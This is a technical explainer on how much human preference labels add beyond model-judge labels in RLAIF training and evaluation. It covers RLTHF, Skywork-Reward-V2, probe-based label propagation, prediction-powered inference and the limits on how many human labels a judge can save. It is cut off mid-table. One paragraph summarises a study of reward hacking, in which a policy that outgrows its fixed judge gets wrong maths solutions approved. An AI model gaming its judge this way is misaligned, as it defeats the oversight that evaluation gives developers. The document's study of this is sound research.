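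With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. With an untrained and much less accurate version of the same judge, the policy finished at 542. A developer who chose the more accurate judge and trained for too long could therefore have ended up with the lower-rated policy.

The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on Reddit users' votes and matched them on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues don't claim that people would rank the policies the same way, and a limited check with another model judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

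### Evidence from current models

Few published experiments from 2025 or 2026 compare human and model labels directly, and even fewer do so for current frontier models. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still cites Lee and colleagues' experiment as evidence of how close AI feedback comes to human feedback. The closest recent comparisons, such as the probe experiments described at the start, used small policy models.

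One reason may be that many developers no longer collect a full set of human labels to compare with. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 1.25 million prompts for reinforcement learning, built without any human annotators. Other projects, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mix human and model labels. Lee and colleagues also tried a mixture, which did no better than human labels alone.

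Researchers sometimes ask people to check the final policy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy trained with an automated reward pipeline against its starting model. The majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7 per cent of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7 per cent, with ties in the rest. The majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3 per cent and the starting model in 13.3 per cent. People called more ties, but they favoured the trained policy by at least as large a ratio. The check was small and used non-experts. It shows that the training helped, but not what human labels would have added, because it included no policy trained on them.

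The older results may also not carry over to the most capable models. PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policies it labelled for, and GPT-4 was far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. The GRAPE survey reports a criticism that many gains from RLAIF may come from using a much stronger model for feedback. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that a developer building a state-of-the-art model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

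*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) deliberately studies the harder case, where the policy soon overtakes its judge at maths. The two start out about equal, but the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed while the policy improves. The problems have known answers, so the researchers can tell when the judge approves the policy's wrong solutions. Most tasks that need preference labels have no known answers, so a developer would have to rely on people to notice the judge's mistakes.

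But a stronger judge isn't always necessary. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpful dialogue, the same PaLM 2 Extra-Small checkpoint was both the starting policy and the judge that scored its responses. Human raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the policy trained on human labels. The human labels were the inconsistent ones from Anthropic's earlier project, and the policy was a small model from 2023.

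## Adding a small share of human labels to model labels

A developer with a working model judge usually has to decide whether to pay people for a few thousand labels as well. Most of the experiments above compare only all model labels with all human labels, so they don't show how much a small share of human labels would add. Suppose that a policy trained on model labels wins 60 per cent of comparisons and one trained on human labels wins 66 per cent. Replacing a tenth of the model labels with human ones would add 0.6 points if every human label helped equally, but it might add 4 if that first tenth corrected the judge's worst mistakes.

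Partial substitution tests mixtures between all-model and all-human labels. Researchers keep the same response pairs, replace a growing share of the model labels with human ones, and train again at each step. The improvement from one step to the next is the marginal value of the human labels added at that step. As the earlier examples showed, this value can be positive even when the swap difference is zero.

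### Random and targeted labels

The result depends on which pairs people label. Labeling a random sample gives an estimate of how much an average human label adds. Labels targeted at the pairs where the judge is most likely to be wrong should add more.

In an invented example, a judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 200 wrong, while people would get 150 wrong if they labelled them all. If people relabel 250 pairs chosen at random, they replace labels containing about 50 errors with labels containing about 38, so the total falls only from 200 to about 188.

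Suppose instead that the developer can find 250 pairs that contain 150 of the judge's errors. If people again make 38 errors on them, the total falls to 88, compared with 150 from full human labelling. These pairs are probably harder for people too, but the mixture still produces fewer errors than full human labelling as long as people get fewer than 40 per cent of them wrong. Adding a small share of human labels can therefore work better than using only human labels, if the developer can find the judge's errors without already knowing the right answers.

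### How RLTHF looks for the judge's errors

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the suspicious pairs. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works in rounds on a random quarter of the dataset:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs, using a description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it to score the same pairs. For each pair, they subtract the score of the rejected response from the score of the preferred one. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns the reward model found in the rest of the data. A small or negative gap suggests a hard pair or a wrong label.
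3. They rank the pairs by this gap. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, they reverse the labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above that point, up to 4 per cent of the quarter in each round.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with large gaps. They leave out much of the uncertain middle at first and readmit more of it in later rounds.
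5. They repeat steps 2 to 4. The last reward model then labels the whole dataset, and a policy learns from those labels through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Each round uses human labels for 1 per cent of the full dataset. The experiments covered Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and the TL;DR Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. The final versions used 6 per cent of the human labels on HH-RLHF (roughly 9,700) and 7 per cent on TL;DR (roughly 6,500).

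Xu and colleagues also ran five rounds with parts of the method removed, starting from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini. This table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs.

| Human labels, as a share of the full dataset | No human labels used | Human labels without repetition or filtering | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
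| 2% | 74.8% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| 3% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
| 4% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| 5% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

With the full method, about the first 1,600 human labels added 4.9 points and the fifth batch added 0.1. On TL;DR, the gain fell from 3.4 points in the first round to 0.4 in the fifth.

The middle columns show that without repetition and filtering, five rounds of targeted human labels left the reward model no better than one trained without human labels. The corrected pairs were too few to outweigh the wrong labels that remained in the training data. As in Xia and colleagues' test on film reviews, the same human labels helped much more when the researchers did more than mix them in with the model labels.

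### What the labels did for the policy

The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels and compared its responses with those of the supervised model it started from.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
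| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels alone did not improve the policy, while full human labelling raised its win rate by about 6 points and RLTHF raised it by 8. On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of full human labelling. That difference could easily be due to chance, because with about 4,000 test items each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

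Human labels helped more when the model labeller was weaker. On TL;DR, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini lowered the win rate with model labels alone to 56.4 per cent, but RLTHF still reached 62.4 per cent. The same share of human labels therefore raised the win rate by 6.0 points with GPT-4o mini and by 3.1 points with GPT-4o.

The comparison with randomly chosen human labels supports targeting, but it may not isolate the effect of targeting. The random labels apparently went straight into the policy's training data, without the repetition, filtering and relabelling that RLTHF used. Targeted labels were also nearly useless without those steps, so part of RLTHF's lead over random labels may come from the steps themselves. A better control would put randomly chosen labels through the same steps.

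The control's gain is also suspiciously large. GPT-4o disagreed with the reference labels on about a quarter of HH-RLHF pairs, so relabelling a random 6 per cent would change only about 1.5 per cent of the labels. The reward model's accuracy rose by about 1 point, which is plausible, but the policy's win rate rose by 3.3 points. If much of that increase comes from variation between training runs, RLTHF's 2.4-point lead over full human labelling could too.

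### Do noisy human labels explain the result?

Xu and colleagues attribute RLTHF's lead to noise in the human labels, which their filtering partly removes. The original labels do seem to have been a problem. They trained a reward model on all of the labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with this model's scores, which was 25 per cent of HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of TL;DR. Training on the corrected labels raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent on HH-RLHF, but by less than a point on TL;DR.

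But the main comparison already uses the corrected labels, so label errors could explain why RLTHF beat 55.7 per cent only if some survived the correction. One test would be to filter the fully human dataset in the same way, relabel it with the resulting reward model and train a policy on it. If that policy's win rate matched RLTHF's 58.1 per cent, the benefit would come from cleaning the data rather than from mixing human and model labels. Xu and colleagues did not report this test.

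The correction causes a bigger problem for the 6 per cent figure. The researchers reversed every label that didn't match the reward model's choice, so the "human" label on each pair became the model's. Because that model was trained on all 161,000 human labels in HH-RLHF, each of the 9,700 labels in RLTHF reflected patterns from the whole dataset. A developer who paid for only 9,700 human labels would get uncorrected ones, with all their inconsistencies.

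The accuracy figures show how much cleaner the corrected labels are. RLTHF's reward model matched 89.6 per cent of held-out HH-RLHF labels, while by the earlier calculation even a perfect judge would match only about 75 per cent of the original labels. The researchers reasonably argue that raters with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes, but they didn't collect new labels to test this.

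GPT-4o's labels look much better when they are compared with the original human labels. Full human labelling then beats them by 1.8 points instead of 6.5 on HH-RLHF, and by 0.2 instead of 1.0 on TL;DR. The experiment therefore shows that a small share of very consistent labels can help a lot, but the value of a small share of ordinary human labels is still uncertain.

### Human checks with access to tools

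*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a larger mixture in which people labelled new data. Skywork AI built a set of 26 million preference pairs to train reward models. People checked some of the pairs, and language models labelled others using the human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers tested the parts of this process in its first round by measuring the reward model's average score on public benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0.

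The control added new pairs without checking their labels. Having language models check them raised the score by only 0.1 points, which the researchers think may be noise. When people also checked pairs, the score was 2.3 points above the starting model's. Finding human-checked pairs similar to each new one and putting them in the language models' prompt added 0.9 points over plain model labelling. The last two gains seem to be cumulative, because they sum to the 3.2 points the complete procedure gained in a separate test.

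That separate test varied what the human annotators could use:

| What annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Model-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The notes, search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels is therefore indistinguishable from zero. Most of the value came from people who searched for facts and had a language model run code before making the final decision, so citing the 3.2 points as the value of human judgement would include the value of the tools.

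Over eight rounds, the process with human guidance raised the score to 83.0, while a version that relied on language models and the current reward model reached 74.5. The two versions started 2.5 points apart, so human guidance accounts for about 6 points of the final gap. This result is hard to attribute to noise, especially since the gap was already 6 points after one round.

Few of the labels came from humans. The paper gives an upper limit of 500,000 human-verified pairs, but fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which would total roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. These labels could affect millions of other pairs because the researchers used them to find the reward model's weak spots, guide the language models and train a second reward model that filtered the remaining pairs.

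The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs they could not decide. The experiment is therefore better evidence about human checks on facts, maths and code than about human judgements of taste, where a developer might expect people to have the clearest advantage over models.

### Stretching 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* uses 500 labels to label 50,000 more pairs without relying on a language model's stated verdicts. The researchers feed each labelled response into a model, record the activations in its middle layers, and fit the probe mentioned earlier, a simple linear classifier, to separate preferred from rejected responses. In each new pair, the probe labels the response with the higher score as preferred. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the original ones about 58 to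 62 per cent of the time, close to the 63 per cent agreement between annotators.

To find out how many human labels this replaces, the researchers compared the probe-trained policy with policies trained directly on 500 to 5,000 original labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the probe-trained policy won minus the percentage it lost. The researchers trained all the policies with DPO on HH-RLHF.

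| Model | Against 500 labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 | Against 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

Each figure comes from 500 test prompts, so differences of up to about 7 points could be chance. For most of the models, propagating 500 labels helped about as much as doubling the number of human labels. It always helped less than having five times as many human labels. The researchers expect the probe to do better with other training methods, because DPO is especially sensitive to wrong labels.

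Collecting more labels for the probe itself soon stopped helping much. The resulting policy beat or tied with its starting model about 77 per cent of the time when the probe had 250 labels and about 81 per cent with 500, and improved only slightly with 1,000. A linear probe can learn only simple patterns, so extra labels probably help more when the policy trains on them directly.

### When a model judges the outcome

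Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses in the RLTHF experiment, and Qwen 2.5 14B judged them in the comparisons above. Xu and colleagues picked a judge made by a different company from GPT-4o because models can favour responses from their own family. This helps reduce that bias, but not preferences that models from different companies share.

Suppose a policy trained on human labels is compared with one trained on model labels on 100 prompts. People and the model judge pick the same winner on 80 of them, and the human-label policy wins 44 of those. On the other 20, people pick the human-label policy 14 times and the judge picks it the remaining 6. Its win rate is 58 per cent with people and 50 per cent with the judge. Training on human labels improved the policy in a way that people value and the judge doesn't reward, so the labels appear to have added nothing when the judge does the rating.

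Random errors by a judge shrink the measured value of human labels, but only consistent differences in taste can remove or reverse it. For example, if a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random fifth of prompts, a true win rate of 58 per cent is measured as about 55.

With Claude as the judge, the corrected human labels still beat GPT-4o's by 6.5 points on HH-RLHF. The 1-point gap on TL;DR could be an underestimate. RLTHF might also have benefited from the judge, because its final labels still included some of GPT-4o's preferences. That is unlikely to fully explain RLTHF's result, since GPT-4o's labels alone gave the lowest win rate.

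The small human evaluation in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* shows that a model judge can err in the other direction too. Four people compared 250 pairs of responses, spread over six comparisons between policies. The paper reports that people and the model judge agreed on the direction every time, but its own figures for Llama 3.2 3B trained with identity preference optimisation (IPO) are in conflict:

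| Probe-trained policy (500 labels) against | People: won / lost | Model judge: won / lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy trained on 50,000 original labels | 76% / 19% | 34% / 45% |
| Policy trained on random labels | 53% / 26% | 28% / 54% |

The human figures, including the 76 per cent mentioned at the start, are based on an average of only about 40 comparisons each, but a 76–19 split is unlikely to be due to chance. In this case, the extra human labels looked useful according to the model judge, but people thought the policy trained on them was worse.

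The training may also have gone wrong. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the model judge preferred the IPO policy trained on random labels to the probe-trained version of the same model 92 per cent of the time. A policy that learns less from random labels can easily beat one that training has damaged, so the IPO results are weak evidence of what the labels were worth. The four DPO comparisons are more reassuring. Human and model evaluation both put the policy trained on 50,000 labels well ahead for both models tested. With Gemma, both also preferred the probe-trained policy to the one trained on random labels. With Llama, people rated those two policies level.

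When no suitable judge exists, researchers can compare a policy's responses with ones the target group has already preferred. The same study did this for people aged 18 to 24 in Africa, using the PRISM dataset. In six of eight configurations, training a policy through a probe with 500 of the group's labels produced responses closer to the preferred ones than training a policy directly on all the group's labels. Similarity is a weak measure of quality, though, because a good response can differ from the reference and a bad one can resemble it.

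A convincing check of RLTHF would need people to compare the RLTHF policy directly and blind with the one trained on full human labels. These raters should come from the population whose preferences the labels represent and follow the same instructions, but should not have supplied any training labels. The labels should be newly collected and not corrected by a model that has seen the full dataset.

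If ties are not allowed, the test would need about 2,200 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 53–47 split, or about 800 for a 55–45 split. Researchers would also have to train each policy several times. The 2,200 comparisons would be fewer than a quarter of the 9,700 human labels that RLTHF used for training on HH-RLHF.

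## How many human labels a model judge saves in evaluation

People may not have to make all 2,200 comparisons needed to detect a 53–47 split. A developer can get the same precision from fewer human comparisons by running a model judge on a much larger set of prompts and using people to measure the judge's error. If the judge agrees with people about as often as those described earlier, this usually saves less than half of the human labels.

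### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a system's outputs people would pass. A model judge scores 10,000 outputs and passes 70 per cent. The developer picks another 200 at random from the same source, and both people and the judge score them. People pass 62 per cent of the 200 and the judge passes 68 per cent. The judge was 6 points too lenient on this sample, so the developer subtracts 6 points from 70 and estimates that people would pass 64 per cent.

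This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Dorner and colleagues analyse for model judges. If $s$ is the human score for an output and $\tilde s$ is the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ outputs that only the judge scored, and the second covers the $n$ outputs that both scored. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is terrible, because the second part removes the judge's average error. Its variance is

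$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

The first term nearly disappears when the judge scores thousands of outputs. The second depends on how much the gap between the human and judge scores varies across outputs. Suppose the judge passed 20 of the 200 shared outputs that people failed, and failed 8 that people passed. The 95 per cent margin of error is then 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 points for the 200 human labels alone.

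With a poor judge, the correction can make the estimate worse. If people pass half of the outputs and the judge flips a coin, the variance is twice that of the human labels alone. Developers can avoid this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The best weight on the corrected estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

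This value is zero for the coin-flipping judge. In the example it is about 0.71, which moves the estimate to 63.4 per cent and reduces the margin to 4.9 points.

The *sample efficiency factor* is the variance of the human average divided by the variance of the combined estimate. In the example it is 1.92, so the 200 human labels are as good as 384 would have been without the judge. The factor can never exceed

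$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no other unbiased method does better using only these scores. A cleverer formula therefore won't get around the limit, although extra information about the outputs might.

### From agreement rates to labels saved

The calculation is simplest when people pass half of the outputs and the judge wrongly passes as many outputs as it wrongly fails. If the judge agrees with people on a fraction $r$ of outputs, both pass an output with probability $r/2$, so the covariance of their scores is $r/2 - 1/4$. Each set of scores has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation is $2r-1$.

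| Agreement rate | Squared correlation | Highest possible factor | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.19 | 840 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.26 | 190 |

A judge with 85 per cent agreement would reduce the 2,200 human comparisons to about 1,120. At 70 per cent agreement, the developer would still need about 1,850.

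Part of the limit comes from noise in the human labels. In the earlier example where two people agreed 75 per cent of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with one of them only 85.4 per cent of the time. It would therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of exactly 2. The developer doesn't know that the judge is perfect, and can check it only against human labels that contain errors.

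The saving is often smaller when most outputs pass. Suppose people pass 90 per cent of the outputs, and the judge agrees with them on 85 per cent each of the good and bad outputs. The agreement rate is still 85 per cent, but the highest possible factor falls from 1.96 to 1.35. Because bad outputs are rare, most of the judge's "fail" verdicts are wrong.

### Why extra judge labels soon stop helping

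*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives the variance both when the developer knows the judge's error rates and when the developer has to estimate them. With known rates and large samples, the factor is $1+(N/n)\rho^2$, which keeps growing as the judge scores more outputs. With estimated rates, it is

$$\frac{1}{1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2}$$

With 200 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a squared correlation of 0.49 between the two, a developer who knew the judge's error rates could get the precision of 25.5 times as many human labels. Since the developer must estimate those rates from the 200 human labels, the factor is 1.92. A million judge labels would raise it only to 1.96.

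A judge's bias can differ between systems, so developers can't measure its error rates once and assume they hold for every later system. Each new system may need its own human labels.

Rough knowledge of the rates still helps a little. The constrained method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* keeps the estimated rates within a plausible range calculated from the human labels. On real datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods. Estimating the rates separately for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident increased the reduction to about 30 per cent at most, equivalent to having about 40 per cent more human labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The constraint also introduces a small bias, which can outweigh the benefit if the range is wrong.

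### When the evaluated model is as good as the judge

New frontier models are often the hardest to evaluate because they may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case a judge can at best double the effective number of human labels. Their proof assumes that the judge agrees with the human standard at least 50 per cent of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets its outputs right. Under these conditions, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, which gives the limit of doubling.

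Suppose a new model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with the human standard on 90 of the 100. If the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 right ones, half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong, and the developer can't discover that without human labels. The factor is then at most 1.8. If the judge instead misses 5 of the wrong answers and fails 5 right ones, its agreement rate is still 90 per cent, but the factor is at most 1.25.

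The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's score, which makes sense only when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. In a yes-or-no quiz marked with the judge's own answers, the two numbers are directly comparable because the judge's agreement rate equals its own accuracy on the quiz. The theorem also assumes pass-or-fail scores, randomly chosen outputs and an unbiased estimate.

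Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a firm verdict, but for these judges they prove it only for prediction-powered inference. They also relax the condition that the judge is no better than the evaluated model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 4, and one that makes a quarter as many can reduce it by a factor of up to 8.

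They tested the limit on MMLU, again using one model's answers to mark another's. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the evaluated models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The highest possible factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when strong judges marked Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 marked the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

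GPT-4 judged comparisons between six chatbots on MT-Bench, with expert votes as the standard. The factor came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. That fits the 85 per cent agreement reported for GPT-4 on MT-Bench with ties dropped, which gives a factor of 1.96 in the table above.

In a further MMLU test with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using probabilities raised the factor for every evaluated model, but the factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

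Developers have since replaced all of these models. But better judges don't automatically raise the factor, because the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model under evaluation, and those models have improved too.

The main exception is a task that is easier to judge than to do. In the factual test described earlier, a judge with the correct answer in its prompt matched a human annotator 98.0 per cent of the time. If passes and fails were equally common and the errors symmetric, such a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of almost 13. A specialised judge trained on plenty of labelled data, or a strong judge scoring a small, cheap model, could also exceed a factor of 2. The same limits apply when people provide the cheap scores, for example when a developer uses crowdworkers to save experts' time.

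### Planning how many labels to collect

Kim turns this reasoning into a design formula. A developer first decides how many human ratings the study would need without a judge, $n^*$. The model then rates $N$ outputs and people rate a random share of them, $\pi$. The combined estimate has the target precision when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma^2+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

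Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human ratings. It cancels, and solving for the number of human ratings, $n=\pi N$, gives

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^*-\rho^2}$$

For a target of $n^* = 200$, a squared correlation of $\rho^2 = 0.7$ and $N = 2{,}000$ model ratings, $n$ is $600/9.3$, or about 65 human ratings. As $N$ grows, $n$ approaches $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60.

| Model ratings | Human ratings needed if $\rho^2 = 0.7$ | Human ratings needed if $\rho^2 = 0.36$ |
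| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 93 | 157 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 138 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 133 |
| 20,000 | 61 | 129 |
| No limit | 60 | 128 |

The first few hundred model ratings do most of the work. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 saves only four human ratings in either column.

A squared correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for many tasks. With two equally common verdicts and symmetric errors, it requires about 92 per cent agreement, and it would reduce the number of human ratings needed by a factor of 3.3. A pass-or-fail judge no better than the model it evaluates cannot achieve that reduction. The right-hand column corresponds to 80 per cent agreement, where the developer still needs about two-thirds as many human ratings as without a judge.

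The saving also depends on the judge's price. At the 2023 prices given earlier, $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4, a thousand human labels cost $670. With 85 per cent agreement, the cheapest equivalent design uses about 656 human labels and 2,200 model labels and costs about $570. This saves 15 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if model labels were free. Judges that cost less than a cent per label would bring the saving much closer to 49 per cent.

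Kim's estimator works much like prediction-powered inference. It predicts each human rating from the model's rating, then uses the outputs that people rated to correct the predictions. Because the developer sets the chance that a person rates each output, the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor. This doesn't hold for a convenience sample, where nobody knows why people rated some outputs and not others.

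The developer has to estimate the squared correlation from a pilot study, and an estimate from a small pilot can be far off. If 50 pilot items give a squared correlation of 0.7, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.82, assuming roughly normal ratings. The minimum number of human ratings needed to match the precision of 200 could then be from about 36 to 94. If the true value is 0.5 and the developer collects only 65 human ratings with the 2,000 model ones, the study will be as precise as one with 126 human ratings, well short of the target. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

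The formula also takes human ratings as the standard, so the earlier concerns about ambiguous questions still apply.

### Giving more human labels to harder outputs

Developers can also save labels by having people rate more of the outputs on which the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 outputs fall into two equal groups. The squared correlation is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the target is again 200. The fewest human labels that meet the target are 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second.

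If people rated the same share of both groups, the study would need about 101 ratings, so the better allocation saves only 7 per cent. Kim found savings of up to 12.9 per cent when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, and just over 2 per cent when they were 0.6 and 0.3. A bad allocation can waste far more ratings than a good one saves. A design with 150 ratings from the reliable group and 45 from the other also meets the target, but needs 195 ratings in total.

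These savings are small compared with what targeted labels seemed to achieve in training, where each human label could correct a particular error. In evaluation, the human-rated outputs also have to represent all the outputs that people don't rate. If people rated only the outputs where the judge seemed wrong, the developer would overestimate the judge's error rate. Every output therefore needs some known chance of a human rating, including those that the judge almost certainly scored correctly.

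### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Prediction-powered inference also requires the human-labelled outputs to resemble the ones under evaluation. Developers often have an old set of human labels and want to reuse it for a new system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction for this case. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, which is the share of correct responses it passes, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, the share of incorrect responses it fails. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of all responses, the corrected estimate is

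$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of correct responses and fails 70 per cent of incorrect ones. If half of a system's responses are correct, the judge rightly passes 45 per cent of all responses and wrongly passes 15 per cent, for a raw score of 60 per cent. The formula corrects this to $0.3/0.6$, or 50 per cent. For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, the raw score is 84 per cent. Without the correction, the weaker system's score is 10 points too high and the stronger one's is 6 points too low, which shrinks a true gap of 40 points to 24.

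The correction is less precise than it looks, because errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity carry over into the result. The table shows the margin of error for this judge when half of the responses are correct, with 200 human labels and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.9 points |
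| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±5.5 points |

In this example, the developer would get a more precise estimate by averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge. The correction loses precision because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the labelled responses people passed. Even in the most favourable case, when half of the responses are correct, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 85.4 per cent on both before the correction beats human labels alone.

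Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Alpaca-13B with other models. None was accurate enough for its corrected scores to beat the same number of human labels, although the stronger judges came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six older chatbots in the arena data, calibrating the estimates with a tenth of the human votes. The correction removed nearly all of the judge's bias, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

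There is a stronger case for the sensitivity and specificity correction when the mix of good and bad responses has changed. Suppose half of the responses in the old human-labelled set were correct, so people passed 50 per cent, while the judge passed 60 per cent. A new system gets 80 per cent right, and the judge passes 78 per cent of its responses. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old 10-point difference and give 68 per cent. The sensitivity and specificity correction gives $0.48/0.6$, or 80 per cent, which is the true rate.

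That result depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. If the new system's wrong answers are more persuasive than the old one's, the judge will pass more of them and the correction will be wrong. A developer who can afford fresh human labels for each system avoids this problem and can use prediction-powered inference.

### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

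Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a small human-labeled sample to estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The test accounts for uncertainty in both estimates, so it controls the chance of certifying a system that fails too often.

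In one of their comparisons, the limit was a 25 per cent failure rate, and the test used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. It allowed a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying a system at the limit. A judge that catches 90 per cent of failures and flags 20 per cent of good responses would flag 37.5 per cent of the responses from such a system. If the developer knew the judge's rates, a system would pass when the judge flagged fewer than 36.7 per cent of its responses, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 24 per cent. With rates estimated from the 100 human labels, the threshold drops to about 31.2 per cent, or a true failure rate of 16 per cent.

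A test using only the 100 human labels would certify the system at an observed failure rate just below 18 per cent, so this judge makes certification harder. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a better judge would help. They call the loss from not knowing the judge's error rates the "oracle gap", and found it in every practical method they tried, including versions of prediction-powered inference. Those versions were more likely to certify a safe system than Feng and colleagues' own test, but that test shows the developer what kind of errors the judge makes.

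### Adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the saving for systems that search a set of documents before answering a question. They wanted to estimate how often a system followed a simple policy: answer correctly if the search found the necessary documents, and otherwise admit to not knowing. Starting with 200 human-labelled examples, they added labels from GPT-4o-mini and used a statistical model of its errors to combine the two.

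| Judge labels added | Interval width, following the policy | Average error, following the policy | Interval width, correct answers | Average error, correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
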